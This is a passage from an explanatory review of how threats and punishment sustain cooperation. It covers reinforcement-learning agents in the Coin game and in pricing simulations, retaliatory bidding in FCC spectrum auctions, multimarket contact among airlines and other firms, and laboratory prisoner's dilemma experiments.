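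Two of the algorithms learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and averaged 5 per round. One, M-Qubed, starts with very optimistic estimates and switches to its security strategy if its losses pass a set limit. The other repeats an action that meets its current aspirations and otherwise chooses at random. M-Qubed also learned to contest against opponents that always contested, and it eventually took over the population in an evolutionary tournament. Crandall did not force one of two cooperating learners to enter gate 1, so the results don't establish that a threat kept the learners away from it.

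### Measuring the offence in the Coin game

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built the threat into the agent and used learning to fill in the details. In their Coin game, two players move around a five-by-five board on which coins of two colours appear. A player gets 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Both do best if each leaves the other's coins alone, but each is tempted to take every coin it can reach. The game lasts about 500 steps and isn't repeated, so a player has to punish an offence within the same game.

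Their agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, works as follows:

1. In training, two copies play each other to maximise their own rewards, which yields a selfish policy. Two more copies maximise the sum of both players' rewards, which yields a cooperative one.
2. The agent starts the game with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner makes a move that this policy would not have chosen, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times. In half of the simulations the partner makes its actual move, and in the other half it makes the cooperative one. Both players cooperate afterwards. The difference in the partner's average reward is an estimate of what it gained.
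3. The agent adds up these gains. Once the total passes a threshold, it uses more simulations to find how many steps of selfish play would cost the partner more than it gained.
4. It plays selfishly for that many steps and then cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

The last step makes this rule closer to "one contested round, then peace" than to tit-for-tat, which requires the offender to give way first. The punishment is also easier to make credible than Godfather's because, if the selfish training has converged, neither player can gain by changing its policy while both are playing selfishly. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, without estimation errors, the partner does best to cooperate if it would always lose more from a switch to selfish play than the most it could gain by cheating.

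They compared the agent with three others. One of these used Munoz de Cote and Littman's approach, adapted to a single game. If its partner ever makes a move that the cooperative policy would not have chosen, this agent plays selfishly for the rest of the game.

| Strategy in the Coin game | Payoff against a copy of itself | Payoff against a selfish partner, compared with playing selfishly | What a partner gains by cooperating instead of playing selfishly |
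|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Permanent punishment | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat is the only agent that makes cooperation the better choice for its partner. It loses some points to a selfish partner because it keeps returning to cooperation, but it loses far fewer than an agent that always cooperates.

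Permanent punishment fails because the agent treats harmless differences as offences. There may be several equally good routes to a coin, and two separately trained policies won't agree on every step. The agent soon sees an unexpected move and never cooperates again, so it does almost the same as a purely selfish agent. In the original grid game, both players know the plan exactly and can recognise any departure from it. When players don't know the plan exactly, measuring how much a move gained the partner works better than checking whether the partner made the expected move.

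The same pattern appeared in a version of the video game Pong in which a player gains 1 point for scoring and the other loses 2. The cooperative agents gently hit the ball back and forth. An agent paired with approximate Markov tit-for-tat gained 2.5 points by cooperating, while an agent paired with any of the other strategies lost at least 14 by doing so.

A partner that follows a fixed selfish policy may not be very good at cheating, so Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new selfish learner in the Coin game against teachers that each played a fixed strategy. The learner came to take all the coins when its teacher always cooperated. It did the same when its teacher was always selfish, but learned more slowly because the teacher had usually collected the coins first. With approximate Markov tit-for-tat as its teacher, it learned to cooperate, and both players earned more. This is stronger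 evidence than a test of one forced deviation, because the learner could search for any profitable way of cheating. They couldn't repeat the experiment in Pong, where training was unstable.

### Punishing a learning rule

An agent's partner may keep learning after they start to interact, so an early selfish move could be an honest mistake by a partner that is still learning to cooperate. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché treat the choice of a learning algorithm as a move in a larger game. Two people or organisations each choose an algorithm to act for them, and their payoffs are the average rewards the algorithms collect. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither side could do better by deploying a different algorithm.

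In the proposed method, learning tit-for-tat, each agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises the sum of both players' rewards and a punishment policy that minimises the other player's reward, as FolkEgal's attack strategies do. It punishes a partner that doesn't appear to be learning the cooperative policy.

The agent can see only its partner's moves, not its algorithm, and some of those moves are random exploration, so it fits two models to them. In one, the partner is learning to cooperate and explores at some unknown rate. The other is flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour. If the flexible model fits clearly better, the agent concludes that the partner is not cooperating and punishes it for one episode of 20 steps. It also signals that it is punishing. An agent that receives this signal ignores the punishing moves when it judges its partner and doesn't retaliate, which prevents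 the alternating retaliation of ordinary tit-for-tat. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent sends no such signal.

Clifton and Riché tested the method in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin game, with ten runs of each pairing. Two agents using the method learned to cooperate fully with each other. To look for weaknesses, they also built an exploiter that simulates the agent's test and plays selfishly whenever it predicts that the agent won't notice. The exploiter also ended up cooperating, apparently because it came to expect punishment. Against an ordinary selfish learner, the agent punished its opponent and earned little itself.

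A more sensitive test makes an agent harder to exploit but lowers its payoff against agents like itself. With payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, two agents that were quick to suspect each other averaged about −1.24 over 4,000 steps, while two cautious agents averaged −1.11. An exploiter that expected a cautious test got −0.98 against a cautious agent, which got −1.41, but only −1.81 against a suspicious one. In the equilibrium of this game, one side usually deploys a cautious agent and occasionally a suspicious one, while the other side deploys an exploiter 12% of the time. Over longer periods, every pairing converged to cooperation.

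These results depend on each agent knowing the other's rewards, which Clifton and Riché consider perhaps their most restrictive assumption. Without this knowledge, an agent couldn't work out which policy its partner should be learning, and the partner might gain by misrepresenting its rewards.

Foerster and colleagues (2018) had used a model of the partner's learning differently. In their method, learning with opponent-learning awareness, an agent considers how its own behaviour will change the partner's next update, and adjusts its policy to steer that update. The agent has no separate test for an offence and no set punishment, so cooperation between such agents does not by itself show that they have learned to respond to a defection.

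### Which threats do learners settle on?

In every experiment so far that tested a threat, a designer supplied the threat. Geng and colleagues analyse what happens when both players are learners that remember both players' moves from the last round. These learners could in principle learn tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift or permanent contest, since all three rules need only one round of memory.

The game is their donation game without the degraded state, so paying the cost c always gives the other player the same benefit b. Refusing to pay corresponds to contesting the goal. A pair of rules is stable under learning if it passes the one-shot deviation test, with ties excluded, after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round, so learners can settle only on credible threats.

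- Permanent contest can be stable if δ > c/b.
- Win-stay, lose-shift is stable if δ > c/(b − c).
- Tit-for-tat is never stable.

The first two conditions are this game's equilibrium thresholds for permanent contest and for one contested round followed by peace. Tit-for-tat fails for the reason Kalai and colleagues identified. A learner facing it does better by always cooperating if δ is above c/b and by never cooperating if δ is below it, so two tit-for-tat players that keep learning will drift away from the strategy.

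In simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.999, learners that always refused at first switched to win-stay, lose-shift. Permanent contest was less robust, becoming unstable when the learners were very patient and explored rarely. These simulations are the clearest evidence among the studies here that learners can find a credible threat on their own. Geng and colleagues didn't need to force a deviation, because a learner's table of estimates shows what it would do after each outcome. Nobody can read the rule of a deep network or a language model this way, so a forced deviation is the more practical test for those agents.

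Memory makes such a threat possible, but learners don't always discover it. Always refusing is also stable, and the learners escaped it because they based each update on a small sample of rounds, which made their estimates fluctuate. In a related game with two stable outcomes, learners that used larger samples got stuck in the worse one. Lerer and Peysakhovich had also found that permanent defection can be a stronger attractor than cooperation when learners remember one round of the prisoner's dilemma.

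Geng and colleagues also show that learners can cooperate when no threat is possible. In a donation game, two learners with no memory of past rounds may cooperate most of the time if they start with optimistic estimates and explore too little. With b = 2 and c = 1, this can happen if they choose at random in less than about 29% of rounds. Refusing is still the better action in every round, but the learners try it too rarely to correct their estimates.

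Tit-for-tat does appear briefly when agents learn which strategy to use rather than which action to take. Geng and colleagues gave a population of learners 100 strategies that respond only to the partner's last move. The learners first concentrated on always refusing to cooperate, then on tit-for-tat, and then on a generous version that forgives about a quarter of refusals. After that they cycled between generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and a rule that does the opposite of what the partner did. Cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout the cycle, although for part of it many learners used strategies that carried no threat.

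### Do pricing algorithms punish each other?

The best-known claim that learning agents discover threats comes from economics. Calvano and colleagues (2020) had two simulated firms set prices by Q-learning. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' prices from the previous round. The firms ended up charging well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one firm to undercut its rival for one round, the rival cut its price too, and then both returned to the high price. The researchers interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment.

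High prices alone would not show that learning agents use threats. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues prove that prices can rise well above the competitive level when neither seller's algorithm contains a threat. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have. The other can choose its prices at random from a fixed distribution, without responding to its rival. The result holds as long as the second seller earns at least as much as it would from simple random pricing. Some pairs of such strategies form a Nash equilibrium with prices close to the monopoly level.

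Suppose two sellers with no costs compete for one buyer a day, who will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheaper seller. Direct competition would drive the price to 0. Now suppose B instead picks its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 every day. If A charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 1/2. A therefore learns to charge 1/2, and the buyer pays 0.375 on average. A keeps its price up because B's price is often high anyway, not because B would retaliate against a price cut.

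The forced deviation is therefore crucial evidence. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a test that counts a rival's price cut within five steps of a forced deviation as support for cooperation. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) show in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* that this sort of evidence can mislead.

They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' environment, then switched off learning and examined the resulting rules. Prices averaged about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The pattern from the original study reappeared when one firm was forced to undercut the other. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 the firms returned to their earlier prices or price cycle, after about five rounds on average.

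But the rival responded in much the same way when the researchers forced a firm to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its own price from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, close to the competitive price of 1.47. Epivent and Lambin had already reported such price wars after price rises. It would be odd for a cartel to punish a member for charging more, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a rule that punishes any departure from the agreed price can still be an equilibrium.

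The return to high prices is weak evidence too. With learning switched off, the last two prices determine the next two, so every pair of firms must end up at fixed prices or in a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 possible starting points led to the same fixed prices or cycle, so those firms would have returned to it after any disturbance. This doesn't rule out a threat, because two players who use win-stay, lose-shift also return to cooperation from every starting point, and their threat is credible if they are patient enough.

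A more decisive test is whether the punishment makes cheating unprofitable, and it can do this for one kind of deviation while leaving a better one open. The single undercut in the original test was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated how each firm could best exploit its partner's fixed rule over time. Doing so raised the firm's profits by 17.5% on average, and at least one firm could gain in all but one of the 1,024 pairs. Godfather had the same weakness in the game where a player could profit by alternating between offending and accepting the offer.

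The high prices survived because the learners had stopped exploring before finding the profitable deviations, so almost none of these pairs were in a Nash equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, reported that about half of their pairs reached one along the path of play, though rarely a subgame-perfect one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute those figures. They trained most of their pairs for a fixed number of steps instead of waiting for prices to stabilise, and trained only five under the original conditions as a check.

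When they also matched firms from different training runs, still with learning switched off, the excess of prices over the competitive level fell by 80%. The firms had learned a pattern that worked only with the partner they had trained with, whereas a tit-for-tat player makes the same threat to any opponent. When the trained firms faced a rival programmed to punish any undercut forever, they undercut it and accepted the permanent punishment. A table of the same size can hold a hand-written punishment rule, so a lack of memory doesn't explain their failure.

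In an earlier experiment by Calvano and colleagues, firms kept learning after they were matched with new competitors. Their profit gains fell from 85% to about 20% and then partly recovered. Firms that keep learning in a real market might therefore rebuild a high price, but only after tens of thousands of rounds with the new competitor.

Other learning algorithms may produce stronger punishments. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that when a firm was forced to undercut with its best reply to its rival's last price, the rival punished it in every run that reached equilibrium play, and did so more consistently than Q-learners. Rivals also punished the undercut in about 20% of the runs where it was profitable, but too weakly to deter it, and further learning didn't strengthen the punishment. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs, a similar undercut usually lost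 money while a better-planned deviation was profitable, so an unprofitable undercut doesn't by itself show that the learned punishment would deter a firm that planned several rounds ahead.

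## Do people and firms hold such threats in reserve?

A researcher can force a pricing algorithm to undercut its rival and record how the rival responds, but nobody can do that to an airline or a telephone company. Evidence about real firms has to come from occasions when a firm breaks an arrangement on its own initiative, or from prices that are hard to explain without a threat. When a threat works, nobody carries it out, so an observer sees only firms leaving each other alone, which they might also do for other reasons.

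### Licences left to a rival

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning radio spectrum in 1994. In its first broadband auction, thirty companies bid for 99 regional licences. Bidding took place in rounds and stayed open on every licence until a round passed with no new bids. After each round, the FCC published every bid and who made it. The companies could not legally agree in advance on how to divide the licences, but Weber (1997) argues in *Making More from Less* that they could arrange a division through their bids.

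In a simple example, two bidders compete for two licences, each worth 100 to either of them. Each bidder makes the smallest allowed bid on the cheaper licence when it holds neither, and does not bid when it holds at least one. Within two rounds, each holds one licence at close to the opening price. If one bidder tries to win both, the other keeps bidding until both prices are within one bid increment of 100. With an opening price of 0 and an increment of 5, winning both licences yields a profit of at most 10, compared with 95 for settling for one.

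This threat is easier to believe than Bob's in "Destroy the World" because the displaced bidder retaliates by bidding for something it wants, at a price below its own valuation.

In the real auction, American Portable Telecommunications (APT) wanted many of the same licences as WirelessCo, a consortium of Sprint and three cable companies. APT first bid against AT&T for Washington, DC, and the price rose from $130 million to about $212 million in ten rounds. The other companies could see that APT might do the same to them. APT then outbid WirelessCo in Dallas, Detroit and one of its prime targets, San Francisco. After round 97, WirelessCo withdrew its high bids on Tampa and Houston. APT took both in the next round and stopped bidding for San Francisco.

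Near the end of the auction, WirelessCo outbid APT in Houston. APT responded by withdrawing its bids on Pittsburgh and Kansas City, which left it just enough bidding rights to go back into San Francisco, but it never used those rights. WirelessCo had withdrawn its Houston bid at the same time, before it could see APT's response, and in the next round both companies returned to their earlier licences. Weber, who advised APT during the auction, calls his account speculative because it rests on the published bids.

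Retaliating was more complicated than in a repeated game, because it changed what a company could do later. In the final phase, a company's bidding in one round, measured by the population its licences covered, capped its bidding in every later round. No two packages of licences covered the same population, so a company that left its own package to attack a rival might never be able to return. To stay able to respond to an intrusion, companies kept some spare bidding rights until the very end, for instance by bidding on small markets that didn't interest them.

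A year later, the FCC sold similar licences for the same territory. Prices in the first auction had averaged 40.5% of the later ones, and APT had paid about a third. Threats can't explain the whole difference, because the second auction drew 255 bidders and allowed payment in instalments. Weber thinks part of it arose because a small number of bidders could coordinate more easily.

### Coded bids and what they did to prices

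In a later auction, held from August 1996 to January 1997, some bidders made their threats explicit. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how US West and McLeod both bid for Rochester, Minnesota, the FCC's market 378. In round 59, US West bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the high bidder at $287,000 since round 24. US West used the last three digits to show McLeod that the bid was about Rochester. McLeod had to offer $345,000 to get Waterloo back. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, US West bid $62,378 on another of McLeod's licences. McLeod then left Rochester to US West.

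Bidders could also threaten rivals without the code. While NorthCoast and NextWave were bidding against each other for Canton, Ohio, NorthCoast outbid NextWave for the Harrisburg licence, which NextWave had held undisturbed for more than a hundred rounds. NextWave paid $256,000 more to recover Harrisburg and gave up Canton.

Punishments like these cost the punisher little. If the rival takes its licence back, the punisher pays nothing and the rival pays more. The danger is that the rival doesn't respond and the punisher is left with a licence it didn't want. A licence that the rival has long held at a low price is therefore a good target, because the rival will probably still want it at a slightly higher price.

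Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids for retaliation. They looked for cases where a bidder had just lost a high bid to a rival and responded by outbidding that rival in a market where the bidder had shown no recent interest. A computer program found 559 candidates. They checked these by hand and confirmed 37 bouts of retaliation, some lasting several rounds.

| | Bouts | Retaliator soon won the licence it wanted |
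|---|---|---|
| With a market number in the bid | 23 | 12 |
| Without a market number | 14 | 7 |
| Total | 37 | 19 |

The count probably misses some of the most effective threats. If a rival gave way after a single bid without a code, Cramton and Schwartz usually treated this as a coincidence. They also stress that all their evidence of intent is circumstantial.

Only six of the 153 bidders used these methods regularly, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population. Cramton and Schwartz used markets where no one had retaliated to predict what the licences won through retaliation would otherwise have cost. They estimated that the government lost between $12.3 million and $17.5 million, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. Retaliation also raised the prices of the punished licences by about $5.5 million in total.

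They think this estimate misses most of the effect. Bidders retaliated where competition was unusually strong, so prices there were already high. If the threat also kept bidders out of other markets, it lowered prices in the markets without retaliation, which were the ones used for comparison.

They therefore compared bidders instead of markets. On the two blocks of licences open to all companies, the six paid $2.52 per person covered, while the others paid $4.34. Part of this gap came from Sprint, which bought a lot at high prices. After adjusting for Sprint and for the characteristics of each market, the estimates were $3.06 for the six and $4.41 for the others. On the block reserved for small businesses, where competition was stronger, the two groups' average prices were almost the same before adjustment. After it, they were $1.23 for the six and $1.47 for the others.

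This comparison could reflect the effect of threats that nobody carried out, but there are easier explanations. The six companies may have been better at finding bargains, and adjusting for market characteristics does not rule this out.

The FCC later made bidders choose from a list of set increments, which stopped them from hiding numbers in their bids. It also experimented with anonymous bidding, which makes it harder to know whom to punish. In *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Bajari and Yeo compared how often retaliatory and other unusual bids appeared in four auctions. Their data suggest that the new rules constrained bidders, although Bajari and Yeo call the comparison a simple descriptive exercise with several limitations.

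### Why contact in many markets may add nothing

Firms that compete in several ordinary markets can make the same sort of threat, answering a price cut in one market with price cuts in all of them. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when this seemingly much heavier punishment helps firms keep prices high.

Meeting in several markets doesn't help firms sustain cooperation if the firms are identical, the markets are identical and costs rise in proportion to output. Suppose two firms play the simplified prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in two markets at once. If a firm cheats in one market and its rival retaliates in both, the firm gains 2 once and then loses 4 a round, so a δ of 1/3 is enough to deter it. But a firm that will be punished in both markets does better to cheat in both. It then gains 4 once and loses 4 a round,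 so deterring it takes a δ of 1/2, the same as in a single market. Adding more markets increases the temptation and the punishment in the same proportion.

Multimarket contact can help firms sustain high prices when the markets differ. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas 1998) gives an example in which firms can sustain a high price in one market if δ is at least 0.5 and in another if δ is at least 0.707. If they link the two markets, they can sustain high prices in both at any δ above 0.618.

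One way to produce these figures is to let firms change their prices every period in the first market but only every second period in the second. Suppose each market yields a monopoly profit of 2 per period. Two firms can share it and get 1 each, or one can undercut the other slightly and take everything until the other responds, after which price competition leaves both with nothing. The totals for one firm at a δ of 0.65 are:

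| | First market | Second market | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep sharing | 2.86 | 2.86 | 5.71 |
| Undercut the rival | 2.00 | 3.30 | 5.30 |

Sharing would collapse in the second market on its own, because a firm can profit from undercutting for two periods before its rival can respond. In the first market, sharing is worth 0.86 more than undercutting, which outweighs the 0.44 by which it falls short in the second. A firm therefore prefers to keep sharing both markets if it knows that cheating in either will end cooperation in both.

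Each firm must be able to balance its own incentives in this way. If one firm is strongly tempted in both markets, the other firm's lack of temptation doesn't help. *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition* (Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga, 2021) shows that contact is more useful when one firm is easier to deter in the first market and the other is easier to deter in the second. This is more likely if consumers prefer a different firm's brand in each market.

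The result for identical markets also depends on firms caring only about total profit. *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* considers firms that value extra profit less when they are already doing well, perhaps because of taxes or the way they pay their managers. For these firms, multimarket contact always makes collusion easier. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm playing the same prisoner's dilemma in two markets values each round's total profit at its square root. Separate threats deter it from cheating if δ is at least about 0.46, while a threat to retaliate in both markets deters it if δ is at least about 0.41. Cheating in both markets produces one very good round, whose extra profit this firm doesn't value much, followed by a series of very bad ones.

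A linked threat has a drawback if firms can't see each other's prices and have to infer cheating from weak sales. In Thomas's example, each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of a fall in demand that looks like cheating. If the firms treat the markets separately, both markets fall into a price war one time in sixteen. If a fall in demand in either market triggers a price war in both, this happens seven times in sixteen, even though nobody has cheated.

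Firms can do better by punishing less when only one market has gone badly and more when both have. But if demand rarely fluctuates, a firm can cheat in one market and blame bad luck, expecting the other market to look normal. Thomas concludes that linking two markets helps firms collude only if the markets' signals are noisy enough, even though noise makes collusion harder within a single market.

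### Staying out of each other's territory

In these examples, the firms share every market and keep prices high. *Collusion at the Extensive Margin* (Byford and Gans, 2014) analyses an arrangement closer to the contested goal, in which firms collude by staying out of each other's markets. The prize is each firm's home market, which the other could enter but leaves alone.

The Australian competition case against the newspaper publishers Rural Press and Waikerie involved an explicit threat of this kind. Waikerie had started selling its newspaper in an area that Rural Press regarded as its own. Rural Press threatened to start a paper in Waikerie's area, and Waikerie withdrew. The threat left evidence because Rural Press had to communicate it. If an unspoken threat had kept each publisher out of the other's area from the start, it would have been hard to tell whether either had any interest in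 entering.

### Airlines and other industries

Airlines are a natural place to look for such threats because the same companies compete on hundreds of routes. Evans and Kessides (1994), in *Living by the "Golden Rule"*, studied fares on the 1,000 largest domestic routes in the United States. Fares were meaningfully higher on routes where the competing airlines also met on many others. This agreed with what industry experts had told them about the "golden rule", by which airlines avoid undercutting each other for fear that the rival will respond on other routes.

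Fares on a route could be high for reasons unrelated to threats, such as a crowded airport. Evans and Kessides therefore used changes over time to separate the effect of contact from that of a route's fixed features. This is stronger evidence than comparing different routes at one moment, but something else could have changed along with the airlines' networks.

Ciliberto and Williams (2014), in *Does multimarket contact facilitate tacit collusion?*, estimated how far airlines take each other's profits into account when setting fares. Airlines with little contact did not appear to cooperate, while those that met in many markets coordinated almost perfectly. More contact made a difference only where airlines had little or moderate contact to begin with. This pattern fits the idea that once a threat is large enough to deter every worthwhile price cut, a larger one has no further effect.

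According to Eizenberg and colleagues, most studies of other industries, including those of freight and retail lumber, have also found that multimarket contact goes with higher prices. Igami and Sugaya, however, found that the firms in the vitamin cartels of the 1990s did not collude in the way the theory of multimarket contact describes, although they met in several markets.

Eizenberg and colleagues instead estimated whether a linked threat would make a difference if firms used it. They studied packaged hummus and instant coffee in Israel, where the same two companies lead both markets. They used sales and price data to estimate what each company would earn by cooperating, by cheating once and by competing afterwards. They then compared the prices the companies could sustain with and without linking the two markets.

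Linking made little difference in any of the 43 months studied. One likely reason is that the two companies did not each have the stronger brand in a different market. The method can show where linked threats would be pointless, even if nobody knows whether the companies have considered them. Where linking would matter, it can't show that firms do it, because competing as usual is also an equilibrium.

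### What people do in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers know the payoffs and can set the chance of another round. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had students play a prisoner's dilemma with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. R was 32, 40 or 48, and the chance of another round (δ) was 1/2 or 3/4. The threat of permanent contest needs a δ of at least 0.72, 0.4 or 0.08 at these respective values of R, so it could sustain cooperation in five of the six combinations. Cooperation became common in some of those five, but in others experienced players mostly defected. A player who doubts that the other will cooperate in the first place isn't helped by a threat that would work if both relied on it.

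It is hard to tell from people's choices which threat they have in mind. If two players cooperate in every round, one may be ready to play tit-for-tat and the other to contest forever, but their choices will be the same. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore asked participants for their plans directly. After some ordinary play, participants specified how they would start and what they would do after each possible outcome of the previous round. The computer then played the plan for them.

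Three strategies made up the majority of the plans: always defecting, tit-for-tat, and grim trigger, which responds to a defection with permanent contest. Many people therefore do hold a punishment in reserve. The plans are the most direct evidence of this because they include instructions for events that may never happen.

The plans give less reason to think the threats are credible, since tit-for-tat, unlike grim trigger, is rarely subgame-perfect. A computer also carried out the plans, so people had no chance to relent, as with the automatic punishment in the driving experiment. However, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that statistical estimates from people's own round-by-round choices recovered the strategies well, so the plans were not just a result of asking people for them.

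Fewer experiments have tested games whose state changes from round to round. *Experimenting with the Transition Rule in Dynamic Games* (Vespa and Wilson, 2019) compared games where the players' choices determined the next state with games where chance did. When choices determine the next state, a deviation changes what the players can gain or lose later, so a player who uses threats should behave differently in the two kinds of game. Participants responded to the difference in the direction predicted for players whose strategies depend on history.
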